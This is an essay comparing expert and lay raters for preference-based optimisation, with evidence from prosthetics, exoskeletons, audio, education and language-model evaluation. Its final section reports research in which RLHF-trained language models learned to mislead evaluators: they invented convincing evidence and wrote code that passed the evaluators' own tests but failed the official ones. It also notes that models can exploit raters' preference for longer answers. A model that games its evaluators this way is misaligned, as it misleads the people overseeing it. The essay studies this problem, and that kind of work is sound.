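*How to Capture Human Preference* (De Witte, Taets and colleagues, 2025) describes a task whose goal was harder to define than the company's exact goal in the chip game. An industrial robot had to push a square block across a table to a target. The optimiser adjusted four settings of the robot's controller, and after each pair of pushes, a human expert said which was better.

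The team first ran the method in simulation, where a formula replaced the expert. It combined the duration of the push, the final distance from the target and the abruptness of the robot's sideways movements, using weights the expert had chosen. On the real robot, the expert made the choices, with 15 comparisons and 30 pushes per run. The acquisition function that maximises the expected utility of the best option was among the most reliable in simulation and gave the best results on the robot, so the formula was a reasonable guide to which optimiser would work.

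The original formula gave accuracy and smoothness much less weight than the expert did. The team adjusted the weights until the pushes that the expert rated highest also scored best under the formula. Relative to duration, the weight on accuracy rose about 21-fold and the weight on smoothness about 31-fold. Even then, the expert sometimes chose the push that the new formula scored as worse.

The expert-guided runs scored slightly worse on the adjusted formula than runs that used the formula to make the choices. This is weak evidence about the quality of the expert's answers, because the formula was imperfect and the formula-guided runs were optimising the same score used to compare them. Simulations that use a formula in place of an expert have the same weakness, because they assume that the formula already captures the expert's goal.

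De Witte and colleagues then trained a model on all the expert's comparisons and used an ordinary Bayesian optimiser to minimise the learned cost. The expert's opinion of the resulting pushes agreed with the model's predictions. The model also gave a high cost to one slow push that needed a large correction near the end, a fault that the expert's formula had missed. The paper reports that the learned cost matched the expert's choices better than the formula did, but this is weak evidence on its own because the model was trained on those choices. The expert's agreement with the model's predictions for the new pushes is more convincing.

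The expert may have disagreed with the formula because they noticed things it left out, changed priorities during a run or made mistakes. De Witte and colleagues looked for a change in priorities over time and found no clear pattern. They didn't repeat any pairs to measure the expert's consistency. The pushes also varied a little, because someone put the block back by hand each time and its starting position shifted by about three millimetres.

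Since no lay people took part, the study can't show whether an expert was necessary. Anyone can see whether the block reaches the target and how long it takes. A lay rater might well notice a jerky movement too, but would know less about how much it matters to the people who use the robot.

### Knowledge that the candidates do not show

Expert raters should have their largest advantage when quality depends on something that the candidates don't show. In the photo task, most of what made one version better than another was visible on the screen, so a novice could judge the result too, though a professional might see the colours more finely. In the camphor task, a molecule with its oxygen atom facing the copper looks no more stable than one with its oxygen facing away, unless the viewer knows some chemistry.

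Whether a lay rater can judge something can depend on what the rater is shown. A lay rater who sees only the catalogue photo of the red coat can't know that the red is wrong, but almost anyone could compare the photo with a piece of the fabric next to the screen. Likewise, a rater who hasn't read the article may miss a factual error in its summary.

This explanation fits the contrast between the camphor trial and the experiment with 60 people, but so do others. The camphor experts were trained scientists who knew the answer, while most people in the "experienced" photo group had modest skills. Energy is also a much clearer measure of quality than a change in brightness. A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving the camphor task to a few dozen non-experts and telling half of them that oxygen bonds to copper. If hidden knowledge is the main obstacle,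 that one fact should remove most of the gap between those non-experts and the experts.

In the chip game, every player received the six measurements, so even a beginner could judge the quality of a hole. Players had to work out how to improve the recipe, which in PBO is the optimiser's job. The seniors' advantage over the juniors is therefore a reason to ask an expert which ranges to search, but a much weaker reason to reject lay raters.

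In a trial with a food extruder, Erarslan and colleagues had three operators compare samples of a plant-based meat substitute while the optimiser adjusted temperature, water and screw speed. One operator was a novice to intermediate user, one was advanced and one was an expert, though all three already knew the extrusion process. They judged the samples by qualities they could see or feel, such as the length of the fibres and the force needed to tear them.

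The three ended up with clearly different settings, and all were satisfied. Each then tried one to four alternatives of their own, and none preferred them to the optimiser's recommendation. The smallest differences they noticed were similar, with learned thresholds of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05 on the model's utility scale. With only three people, this is only weak evidence that less experienced raters may not be much less sensitive to differences in taste or touch.

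Before the operators began, people who knew the machine had limited the search to ranges chosen so that most recipes would run safely. An operator who expected a recipe to block the extruder could also stop it and reject the sample. The least experienced operator, who had never used this model of extruder, had technical help from a colleague but made all the decisions alone.

Erarslan and colleagues treated each operator's own preference as the target, so the trial had no independent right answer and can't show whose product was best. A trained tasting panel could compare the three final products without knowing who made them, and instruments could measure their texture. The institute uses both methods later in product development.

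## Comparisons of consistency between lay and trained judges

Neither the experiment with 60 people nor the trial with the industrial robot tested whether raters would give the same answers if asked the same questions again. Researchers in prosthetics, audio and education have measured judges' consistency more directly, mostly without an optimiser. Their studies help to separate noise, which more answers can overcome, from differences in what the judges want.

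### A foot that the patient feels and the prosthetist sees

A prosthetic foot that is too soft slaps the ground and gives too little support late in the step, while one that is too stiff jars the leg and can force the knee back too far. Prosthetists, the clinicians who fit artificial limbs, choose the stiffness partly by listening to patients and partly by watching them walk. *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists* (Shepherd and Rouse, 2020) tested these two sources separately, with seven amputees and seven certified prosthetists.

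Each patient wore an artificial ankle whose stiffness a motor could change between walks. The patient walked along a ten-metre walkway and back while a few prosthetists watched from the side. The patient and the prosthetists then indicated, without seeing one another's answers, whether they wanted the foot stiffer or softer. They did this 39 times, three times at each of 13 stiffness levels in random order. Neighbouring levels differed by 7%, and the motor moved in several short bursts so that its sound wouldn't reveal the change.

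The judges compared each foot with an ideal they had in mind instead of with a second foot. Shepherd and Rouse fitted a curve to each judge's answers that closely resembles Thurstone's formula:

P(softer) = Φ((s − m) / (c × m)).

Here s is the stiffness of the foot, m is the stiffness the judge prefers, and c is the coefficient of variation, the judge's noise as a fraction of m. When s equals m, the judge asks for a softer foot half the time. If c is 10% and the foot is 10% stiffer than the ideal, the expression inside Φ equals 1, and the judge asks for a softer foot 84% of the time. A smaller c makes the curve steeper, so the judge's answers switch from "stiffer" to "softer" over a narrower range of stiffness.

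The average coefficient was 5.6% for the patients and 23% for the prosthetists (p = .014). The table shows what a judge with each average coefficient would do, ignoring occasional careless slips.

| Distance of the foot from the judge's own ideal | Patient's answers in the right direction | Prosthetist's answers in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 59% |
| 10% | 96% | 67% |
| 20% | over 99% | 81% |

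When a prosthetic foot's stiffness is 10% off, one answer from the patient carries about as much information as nine from a prosthetist. Neighbouring grades of one common commercial foot differ by about 11%, so a typical patient would nearly always notice a foot that was one grade too stiff. A typical prosthetist assessing the same foot would ask for a change in the wrong direction, by their own standard, about a third of the time.

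The true gap may be wider because of two exclusions. Shepherd and Rouse left out one prosthetist's answers about one patient because they ran in the opposite direction to the curve. They also left out one patient's coefficient because that patient was too consistent for the test to measure. But the prosthetists differed a good deal from one another, so their average describes some of them poorly.

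The prosthetists also preferred stiffer feet than the patients did, by 26% on average, or about two commercial grades. Together, the averages imply that when a foot suits the patient exactly, a prosthetist will ask for a stiffer one about 80% of the time. The size of the disagreement varied by patient, reaching 40% to 50% for two of them but remaining small for two others.

The patients probably benefited mainly from being able to feel the foot, while the prosthetists had to infer its stiffness from the way the leg moved. Several prosthetists remarked that some patients hid the changes by using their knees differently. The walk then looked much the same from the side, although the patient would have felt the extra work. The prosthetists also wrote that a foot looked good over a wide range of stiffness. One prosthetist, who later worked with a patient to find a setting that suited both, largely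 left the decision to the patient because the changes were too small to see.

Practice may explain some of the gap. The patients had about half an hour on the foot beforehand, with an experimenter telling them which way the stiffness was changing, while the prosthetists watched only a short demonstration. The prosthetists' daily work doesn't train them in the fine comparisons of stiffness that the optimiser needs either. They reported fitting patients with one of their three favourite feet 81% of the time, and said that 84% of the time a patient due for a new foot tries only one.

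These results don't show that the softer feet the patients chose were better for them. Shepherd and Rouse had no independent way to tell which stiffness was right, and they warn against reading too much into the 26%. The faults of a soft foot may be easier to see, or the prosthetists may have thought they did more harm in the long term. One very consistent patient moved a long way towards the prosthetist's choice when the two worked together, and explained that the prosthetist possibly knew what would be best in the long term.

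In *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness*, Clites, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) investigated what patients' stiffness preferences might reflect. Seven amputees used an unmarked dial to set the stiffness of their prosthetic ankle while walking on a treadmill. The researchers then measured each person's walk at the preferred stiffness and at up to 30% above and below it. The movements of the artificial and healthy legs matched most closely at the preferred stiffness, which is some evidence that patients judge more than momentary comfort. Preferred stiffness had no significant correlation with body mass, although manufacturers' tables recommend prosthetic feet partly by weight. However, seven people are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

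### Preferences that change with experience

Wearers of a powered exoskeleton can also feel what an observer has to guess, but their preferences may change as they get used to it. *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (Newman, 2022) describes an experiment in which Kim Ingraham and colleagues studied this with an ankle exoskeleton that adds a push at each step. Twelve wearers had never used an exoskeleton, and twelve already knew the technology. They walked on a treadmill and touched points on a blank grid. One axis changed the strength of the push and the other its timing, but nobody told them this, so they had only the feel of the device to go by.

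The first-time wearers took an average of one minute and 45 seconds to choose a setting. The researchers concluded that people find their preferences quickly and reliably by feel alone. They also thought this method might capture preferences an expert would miss. Experts often use height and weight to tune such devices, but neither affected the wearers' choices.

Experienced wearers preferred a much stronger push than newcomers did, but the newcomers' choices moved in that direction during the experiment, so exposure seems to explain part of the gap. The rest could come from the kind of person who works with exoskeletons, since the newcomers did not have time to show how far their preferences would move.

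This drift conflicts with PBO's assumption that a rater's utility stays fixed during the run. Asking an experienced wearer instead might not help, since they might well choose a push too strong for someone's first day. The newcomer is the right person to ask if the setting has to suit them now, but if it has to suit them after a month, it may be better to let them practise and then run the optimiser again.

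The University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* (2023) describes a non-Bayesian optimiser, later built by Ingraham's colleagues, that has wearers choose between two exoskeleton settings at a time. The program tunes the strength of the push, its timing, and how gradually it builds up and dies away. An evolutionary algorithm produces variations on settings that people liked in the earlier experiment, and a neural network trained on that experiment's data ranks them. The wearer then compares the program's suggestion with their previous choice. By the 45th of 50 choices, most people were picking the same setting repeatedly.

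To check the result, the researchers compared each wearer's final setting with ten random but plausible ones. The wearers chose the optimiser's setting 88% of the time on average, according to *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023), the dataset from the experiment. The dataset covers 13 people, who each went through the procedure three times.

It is hard to tell from the 88% how good the settings were. A perfectly consistent wearer would produce this figure if the final setting were better than 88% of random ones, but a wearer who makes mistakes could produce it even if the final setting were the best possible. The result shows that wearers' answers can guide a search through four settings to something they usually prefer to a random alternative. No expert chose settings for the same people, so the result can't be used to compare lay and expert guidance.

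Wearers are much worse at judging their own energy use. Elliott Rouse, who worked on all four of these studies of prostheses and exoskeletons, told the University of Michigan that people are "very insensitive to changes in their own metabolic rate". Engineers usually tune exoskeletons to reduce metabolic rate, so an optimiser with this goal should rely more on measured energy use than on what wearers say, even though the same wearers may be the best judges of comfort.

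A different laboratory partly tested this. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 11 first-time users to tune a hip exoskeleton by remote control while they walked. The exoskeleton pushed the thigh backwards and forwards, and the users adjusted four timings within each stride. This took an average of 10.9 minutes, and users typically tried about 30 settings. Some of their preferred timings differed by more than a fifth of a stride.

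At their preferred settings, the users spent 16.6% less energy on walking than when the exoskeleton gave no help. This is weak evidence that they could sense their energy use, because moving any one timing by as much as 8% of a stride made no significant difference to the saving, so a broad range of settings evidently worked about equally well. Everyone also started from the same sensible settings, and the comparison with no help can't show how much of the saving came from the users' tuning.

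The users were less systematic when they had to search for themselves. They changed only one timing at a time in 97.5% of cases, much like the chip engineers, who rarely changed more than two settings at once. Some explored a timing in only one direction from its starting value. Schäfer and colleagues recommend letting an algorithm choose the candidates and the wearer judge them. PBO divides the work this way, which uses a newcomer's sense of comfort without requiring skill at searching.

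### The same taste in loudspeakers, with more noise

Lay and trained listeners can have the same preferences but differ greatly in how reliably they report them. Sean Olive's *Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners* (2003) compared 12 trained listeners with 256 untrained ones over 18 months. The untrained listeners were audio retailers, marketing and sales staff, professional audio reviewers and college students.

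In *Part 1- Do Untrained Listeners Prefer the Same Loudspeakers as Trained Listeners?*, Olive (2008) describes a double-blind test in which trained and untrained listeners rated four loudspeakers on an 11-point scale, using four pieces of music. A machine moved each loudspeaker into the same position. The two groups ranked the loudspeakers in essentially the same order. The favourites had the flattest frequency response, meaning that they reproduced high and low notes at the most even volume, so both groups were responding to something that instruments could measure.

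Olive measured each listener's performance with the F statistic, which divides the variation in a listener's ratings between loudspeakers by the variation in their ratings of the same loudspeaker. Listeners get a high F if they separate the loudspeakers clearly and rate each one consistently. Random ratings give an F of about 1. In *Part 2* (2008), Olive gives each untrained group's average F as a percentage of the trained panel's: 35% for retailers, 20% for reviewers, 10% for marketing and sales staff, and 4% for students.

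F depends on the square of the ratio between the differences a listener perceives and the listener's noise. Relative to the differences they perceived, the retailers therefore had at least 1.7 times as much noise as the trained panel, and the students at least five times as much. Olive also cites reports that one trained listener is statistically equivalent to eight or more untrained ones. This is the easiest kind of gap for an optimiser to deal with, because ratings from enough lay listeners would lead it to the same loudspeaker as ratings from trained ones.

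The students could have scored low without being careless, because they tended to give all four loudspeakers similar and very high ratings, so even a little noise was large compared with the differences between those ratings. The trained listeners gave lower ratings overall, just as the more experienced people in the 60-person experiment were less satisfied. In Olive's experiment, the stricter judges still ranked the loudspeakers in the same order as everybody else.

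The reviewers' score is more surprising, since they judged audio equipment for a living but their F was only a fifth of the trained panel's. The panel trained with software that teaches listeners to identify and rate distortions in music. It scores them on discrimination and consistency, which is very close to what F measures. Olive also recommends selecting listeners carefully, so part of the panel's advantage may come from choosing people who were already good at the task. Still, the comparison suggests that anyone who needs consistent raters should prioritise practice at the specific judgement over a long career.

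However, comparing only four loudspeakers is a coarse test of whether people's preferences agree. People who rank four clearly different products in the same order may disagree about two that are nearly identical, like those an optimiser compares late in a run.

### The number of comparisons needed for a reliable ranking

Education researchers have studied how many judgements it takes to overcome noise. In comparative judgement, a panel picks the better of each pair of essays, exam answers or other pieces of work. A program then scores every piece, usually with the logistic formula that PBO uses. Unlike PBO, comparative judgement scores a fixed set of items and normally treats each item separately, so comparing two essays gives no direct information about a similar third essay.

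The usual measure of success is the scale separation reliability,

(V − E) / V,

where V is the variance of the scores and E is the average squared error in estimating them. It is close to 1 when the differences between scores are much larger than the uncertainty about each one. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, combined 49 assessments and found that a reliability of .70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and a reliability of .90 takes 26 to 37.

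Panels of experts and peers were more likely than panels of novices to reach a plateau, where a lot of extra work improves reliability only slightly. This would make sense if novices are noisier and so gain more from further comparisons. But a panel can plateau at low or high reliability, so the finding is only weak evidence that novices are less reliable.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets from a wider range of subjects and came to a more lenient conclusion, that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. If researchers want to use scale separation reliability as a guide to whether a second panel would produce similar scores, they recommend aiming for .8 instead of the customary .7.

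By this standard, a typical PBO run has very little data. In the photo task, each version appeared in one round with three others, so even a full ranking gave only three comparisons per version. PBO can work with fewer comparisons because it also learns from comparisons of similar candidates and only needs to find the best one, but it still has little margin for error when the rater is noisy.

A high scale separation reliability doesn't rule out a shared bias, since all the members of a panel may reward the same irrelevant feature.

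### Consistent judges who used the wrong criterion

In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, Jones and Alcock (2014) asked three groups to judge mathematics answers written by first-year university students. The students had 15 minutes to describe a function on one side of paper, including where it was continuous. The judges then saw pairs of answers and decided, without a marking scheme, which showed the better conceptual understanding.

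The experts were 11 mathematics lecturers and nine mathematics postgraduates. The peers were 193 of the students on the course. The novices were nine social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus, so they couldn't follow much of what they were judging. Jones and Alcock analysed 168 answers. They randomly split the experts into two panels, did the same with the peers, and used 1,217 comparisons from every panel, or about 14 per answer.

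| Group | Scale separation reliability | Correlation between the group's two panels | Correlation with the experts' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | .93 and .89 | .86 | – |
| Peers | .73 and .86 | .72 | .77 |
| Novices | .97 | – (one panel) | .64 |

The novices had the highest reliability (.97) and the lowest correlation with the experts. That reliability is probably overstated, because the program chose pairs based on earlier answers, and Kinnear and colleagues point out that such adaptive pairing inflates this measure. Even so, noise in the novices' judgements can't easily explain why they agreed least with the experts.

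A standard correction estimates how well two sets of scores would agree if neither contained noise. It divides their correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Combining each group's two panels gives a reliability of about .92 for the experts and .84 for the peers. The corrected correlation with the experts is about .88 for the peers and .68 for the novices. If the novices' true reliability was only .8, their corrected correlation would be .74, still well below the peers'. Noise therefore accounted for much of the peers' disagreement with the experts, while most of the novices' disagreement came from judging by different criteria.

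In interviews, novices justified their choices entirely by presentation, such as the order of the answer or the clarity of its diagrams. Experts mentioned presentation too, but also pointed out mathematical errors. Jones and Alcock used the size of each scanned file as a rough measure of length, and it had a correlation of .45 with both the novices' and the experts' scores. Students who understood more evidently tended to write more, so a novice who rewarded long answers was often right.

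The experts' scores are open to question as a standard. As an outside check, Jones and Alcock compared both the experts' and the peers' scores with five other tests and assignments from the same course. The average correlation with these assessments was .31 for the experts' scores and .20 for the peers', while the five assessments had an average correlation of .35 with one another. This slightly favours the experts, although the other assessments probably tested different skills.

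The peers came fairly close to the experts with only a five-minute demonstration and about 20 comparisons each, while experts and novices had up to 30 minutes of preparation and made at least 100. Low motivation may have made the peers' judgements noisier, because they didn't affect anyone's grade. One student reportedly chose the worse answer every time out of dislike for the exercise. The program showed students their own work 29 times, and they always preferred it, so Jones and Alcock removed those comparisons.

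Some of the peers probably also shared a misconception. One student noticed that at least half the answers they read called the function continuous everywhere, although it has a jump, and worried that the students who wrote those answers would mark a correct one as wrong. Telling the class about the jump beforehand would probably help more than collecting extra comparisons.

The novices' correlation of .64 probably overstates how well they would guide an optimiser. In a fixed set of student answers, length and understanding go together because the same students produce both. An optimiser that controls length can make a text longer without adding any understanding. If the raters reward length, the optimiser will do this, and the cue that made their judgements fairly accurate at the start will lead the search further from a good answer.

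## Expert and lay raters in the training and oversight of language models

Developers of language models use comparisons much as PBO does, but they collect them from far more people and use them to train a system that controls every word of a text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model. The developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict these judgements by scoring each answer, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. A language model can exploit raters' preference for longer texts, just as an optimiser can.

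### One reward model for thousands of raters

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset of 40,476 pairs of answers from the chip company NVIDIA. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions compared the answers, with three to five people judging each pair. Wang and colleagues used the dataset to train reward models, which give each answer a score.

The standard formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is PBO's logistic formula with β set to 1 for every rater, so the reward model treats all raters as equally reliable. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Wang and colleagues used a version that gives more weight to pairs in which the raters found one answer much better.

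A photo run fits the taste of one person, while a reward model fits thousands of people who may want different things. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one. The formula then gives the short answer a lead of only 0.4, as it would if every rater were close to indifferent. These comparisons alone can't distinguish disagreement between raters from noise in each rater's choices.

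PBO also uses an acquisition function to select the most informative pairs for raters to compare. Wang and colleagues instead took prompts that people had typed into chatbots, balanced the topics, and paired answers from two of 17 language models, without selecting pairs for how informative they would be.

The most important difference is that a PBO program soon shows the rater any candidate it overrates, so the rater can correct the mistake. During RLHF, a language model may write many thousands of answers that nobody reads, and the training reinforces the ones the reward model overrates. Developers can make RLHF more like PBO by collecting fresh comparisons as the language model changes, but this only corrects the reward model's mistakes about what the raters prefer. If the raters share a bias, their new comparisons will reflect it too.

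### Specialists and crowdworkers

Miranda and colleagues collected expert and lay judgements of the same answers in 2024 for MultiPref, the dataset behind their paper *Hybrid Preferences*. *ResponseRank* (2025), which reuses the data, describes 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts, defined as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The official label for each pair is the majority choice across all four judgements, so it hides any difference between the groups. About 26% of the judgements were ties, which did not affect the reward models in *ResponseRank*, just as ties did not affect the photo optimiser.

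Wang and colleagues assigned whole subjects to specialists. Raters of science and mathematics answers needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed work experience in software engineering, and raters of answers in 13 languages other than English needed fluency. General prompts had no such requirement. Agreement was nearly identical for general, science and code prompts, with a weighted kappa of about .90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

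We can learn little about the raters from this high figure, because Wang and colleagues calculated it after removing most of the disagreement. They kept the three closest judgements of each pair, and discarded the pair if even those three were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. If three people had picked at random from the six options, about 28% of the pairs would have passed this filter, and the remaining judgements would have had a kappa of about .8. The share of pairs removed for each group would be a better guide to whether specialists agree with each other more than other raters do.

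The trained reward models provide some evidence of what the specialists contributed. Wang and colleagues tested the models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which both measure how often a reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one.

| Comparisons used for training | Number of pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Coding questions in JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% | 59.5% |
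| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% | 54.8% |

The science specialists' comparisons produced a reward model about as good as the one from the general comparisons, with roughly a quarter as many pairs. Expertise may explain this, but the prompts also differed, and a reward model may need fewer than 18,638 pairs.

The engineers' comparisons produced the lowest score on coding questions. That part of JudgeBench has only 42 questions, so the gap between 54.8% and 59.5% is a difference of two questions. Still, Wang and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the low score. The tests measure only whether a program works, but the instructions told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well, so some of their expertise may have gone into judging qualities that didn't affect the score.

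The specialists didn't prevent a bias towards length either. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on all the general, science and code comparisons, about 43% of which came from specialists. When the correct and incorrect answers were both short, it scored the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. When the incorrect answer was longer, this fell to 59.8%, not far above guessing. For a reward model trained only on the comparisons in other languages, the figure fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. Both started from the same language model, so the comparisons must account for most of the difference, but the two sets of comparisons differed in their prompts, their raters and the companies that managed the raters.

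In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students also generally preferred the more verbose of two documents, although both met the legal requirements. The researchers suggest that legal professionals may associate length with precision. Length may often indicate precision in documents by careful colleagues, but a language model can easily produce a long document that is imprecise.

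*Objection Overruled!* (2024) found that lay people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know who had written it. The model's text was also more complex, with an average readability score of 72 against the lawyers' 57 (higher scores mean harder reading). The researchers note that lawyers tend to hedge and give both sides. Lay readers may mistake this caution for weakness, but no lawyers rated the same advice, so the experiment can't show whether the lay readers chose badly.

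### Clinicians and lay people

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied an easily missed quality of GPT-5.6's answers to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. The model answered each post three times: once with no special instructions, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Raters checked whether each answer soothed the person, reframed the situation by offering another way to see it, or endorsed the person's own account of what happened and who was to blame.

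Two people from a university counselling programme each rated 60 answers. Ninety-four lay people used a simplified version of the same form, with about three ratings per answer. In the first three rows of the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means roughly the agreement expected by chance.

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two trained raters | .80 | .69 | .40 |
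| Agreement between individual lay raters | .27 | .26 | .08 |
| Agreement between the lay and trained averages | .53 | .51 | .41 |
| Behaviours found by both trained raters that the lay majority also found | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Behaviours both trained raters judged absent that the lay majority also judged absent | 59% | 80% | 86% |

Chi and colleagues emphasise that the lay majority missed 40% of the endorsements on which both trained raters agreed. There were only 30 such endorsements, so the true share missed could be anywhere between 25% and 58%.

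Much of the disagreement about endorsement could be noise. The correction for noise used earlier for the mathematics judges gives an agreement between lay and trained raters of about .8 for soothing and reframing. For endorsing, it gives the maximum of 1, because both groups' ratings were so unreliable that the raw agreement of .41 is as high as one could expect. The average of a large lay panel might therefore rank answers by endorsement much as trained raters would. But the underlying figures are very uncertain, and a majority vote would still miss any endorsement that most lay people overlook.

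The lay people found the friend's answers (2.87 out of 4) and the therapist's (2.78) about equally helpful, although in the full set of nearly 9,000 answers the friend endorsed more and reframed less. A reward model trained on such ratings would neither encourage nor discourage endorsement by a language model. Whether that matters depends on how much harm endorsement does. Chi and colleagues did not measure this, and agreeing with someone who has been treated unfairly can be the right response.

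In a small study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated the answers that three language models from 2025 gave to 30 medical questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT-5 highest for accuracy and completeness, while the lay people rated all three about equally well. Lay people tended to find ChatGPT-5's answers harder to understand when physicians found them more accurate and complete.

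The physicians rated accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the answer. Three models can differ in accuracy and still be equally easy to read. A fair test of lay raters would have had both groups answer the same questions.

*Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) reports a much larger gap. Physicians rated physician-written answers 5.0 on average on every measure, while patients' average ratings ranged from 2.1 to 2.5. The physicians' ratings did not vary, which suggests that 5.0 was a fixed reference point rather than the result of independent judgements. The gap shouldn't count as evidence that the two groups disagree so strongly.

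### How far experts agree with one another

A lay rater cannot agree perfectly with experts who disagree among themselves. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark, experienced professionals compared human and AI work from their own occupations, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. If each comparison had one right answer and the experts' errors were independent, each expert would be right about 82% of the time. A lay rater who was right 70% of the time would then agree with an expert on 63% of the comparisons, so a 12-point gap in accuracy would appear as only an eight-point gap in agreement.

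An expert took an average of 109 minutes to assess one piece of work, at a cost of about $86. At that price, assessing the 80 versions in a full photo run would cost nearly $7,000.

Physicians disagree about as often. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, physicians mark whether an answer meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, usually two per case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree only about 35% of the time.

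Few physicians were generally strict or lenient. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the case and included both real differences of opinion and random error. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate the two.

Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that fuller information could reduce the disagreement somewhat, although these gaps explain only about 3% of the variation. Fuller information might help lay raters more, since they have less knowledge to fill the gaps themselves.

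Experts agree far more when the question is concrete. Two clinicians in *SycoEval-EM* (2026) judged whether a language model had given in to a patient's pressure during 95 simulated emergency consultations, and reached a kappa of .94. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI systems on professional tasks, pairs of raters gave the same verdict on 99.8% of pass-or-fail criteria.

Raters agree less on broader questions. Clinicians in *The Persona Paradox* (2026) had a kappa of .43 when judging the safety of answers, even excluding cases in which they had little confidence. They were so unsure about the quality of the models' reasoning that the researchers couldn't calculate agreement. Criteria alone don't guarantee high agreement. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, with a kappa of .51.

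A developer could therefore ask lay raters several concrete questions instead of one about overall quality. Someone with enough knowledge would have to write the questions, and some of them would still need an expert to answer.

Experts can agree and still be wrong. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three communication specialists rated conversations using the same questions and scales as earlier crowdworkers. The specialists agreed on most ratings, but the researchers warn against treating expert ratings as the truth.

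AI graders are now also an alternative to lay raters. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that, on HealthBench's physician judgements, the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 on a standard measure of agreement with physicians, while the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. In the study by Chi and colleagues, two AI judges agreed with the trained raters' average at between .63 and .72, compared with .41 to .53 for the lay average. AI graders are cheap and fairly consistent, so the case for lay raters in these tasks is weaker than it was a few years ago. It remains strong where the goal is to learn what lay people want. Chi and colleagues caution that AI judges may share blind spots with the systems whose text they judge.

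### Answers that raters have no time to check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could spot a language model's wrong answers before and after it was trained on raters' judgements. None of the comparisons above tested the effect of such training.

In one task, a language model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Both groups had relevant skills, so the study tests a shortage of time more than a lack of training. Other people had already established the right answers without a time limit.

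For the stories, Wen and colleagues trained the language model against two reward models. One imitated people who had judged arguments about the same kind of question, and the other learned from general ratings by chatbot users. For the programs, they simply rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. They chose this because their evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

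| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' errors, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more correct. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss, so a vote among many of them would probably have been even less accurate.

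The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the programs after the model was trained (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. One program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its error was easier to find because the code was more clearly organised. With the stories, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

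However, the experiment with stories had a serious flaw. In a re-analysis presented in 2026, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward models never received the story. The language model received only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers convincing.

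Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model, this time using the full stories and a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and letting the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. The other changes may explain some of the improvement, but when the researchers kept them and shortened the stories again, the model learned very little.

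They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the other reward model or the programming task. In the programming task, training had cut off about a third of the prompts and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. They accept the general argument that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

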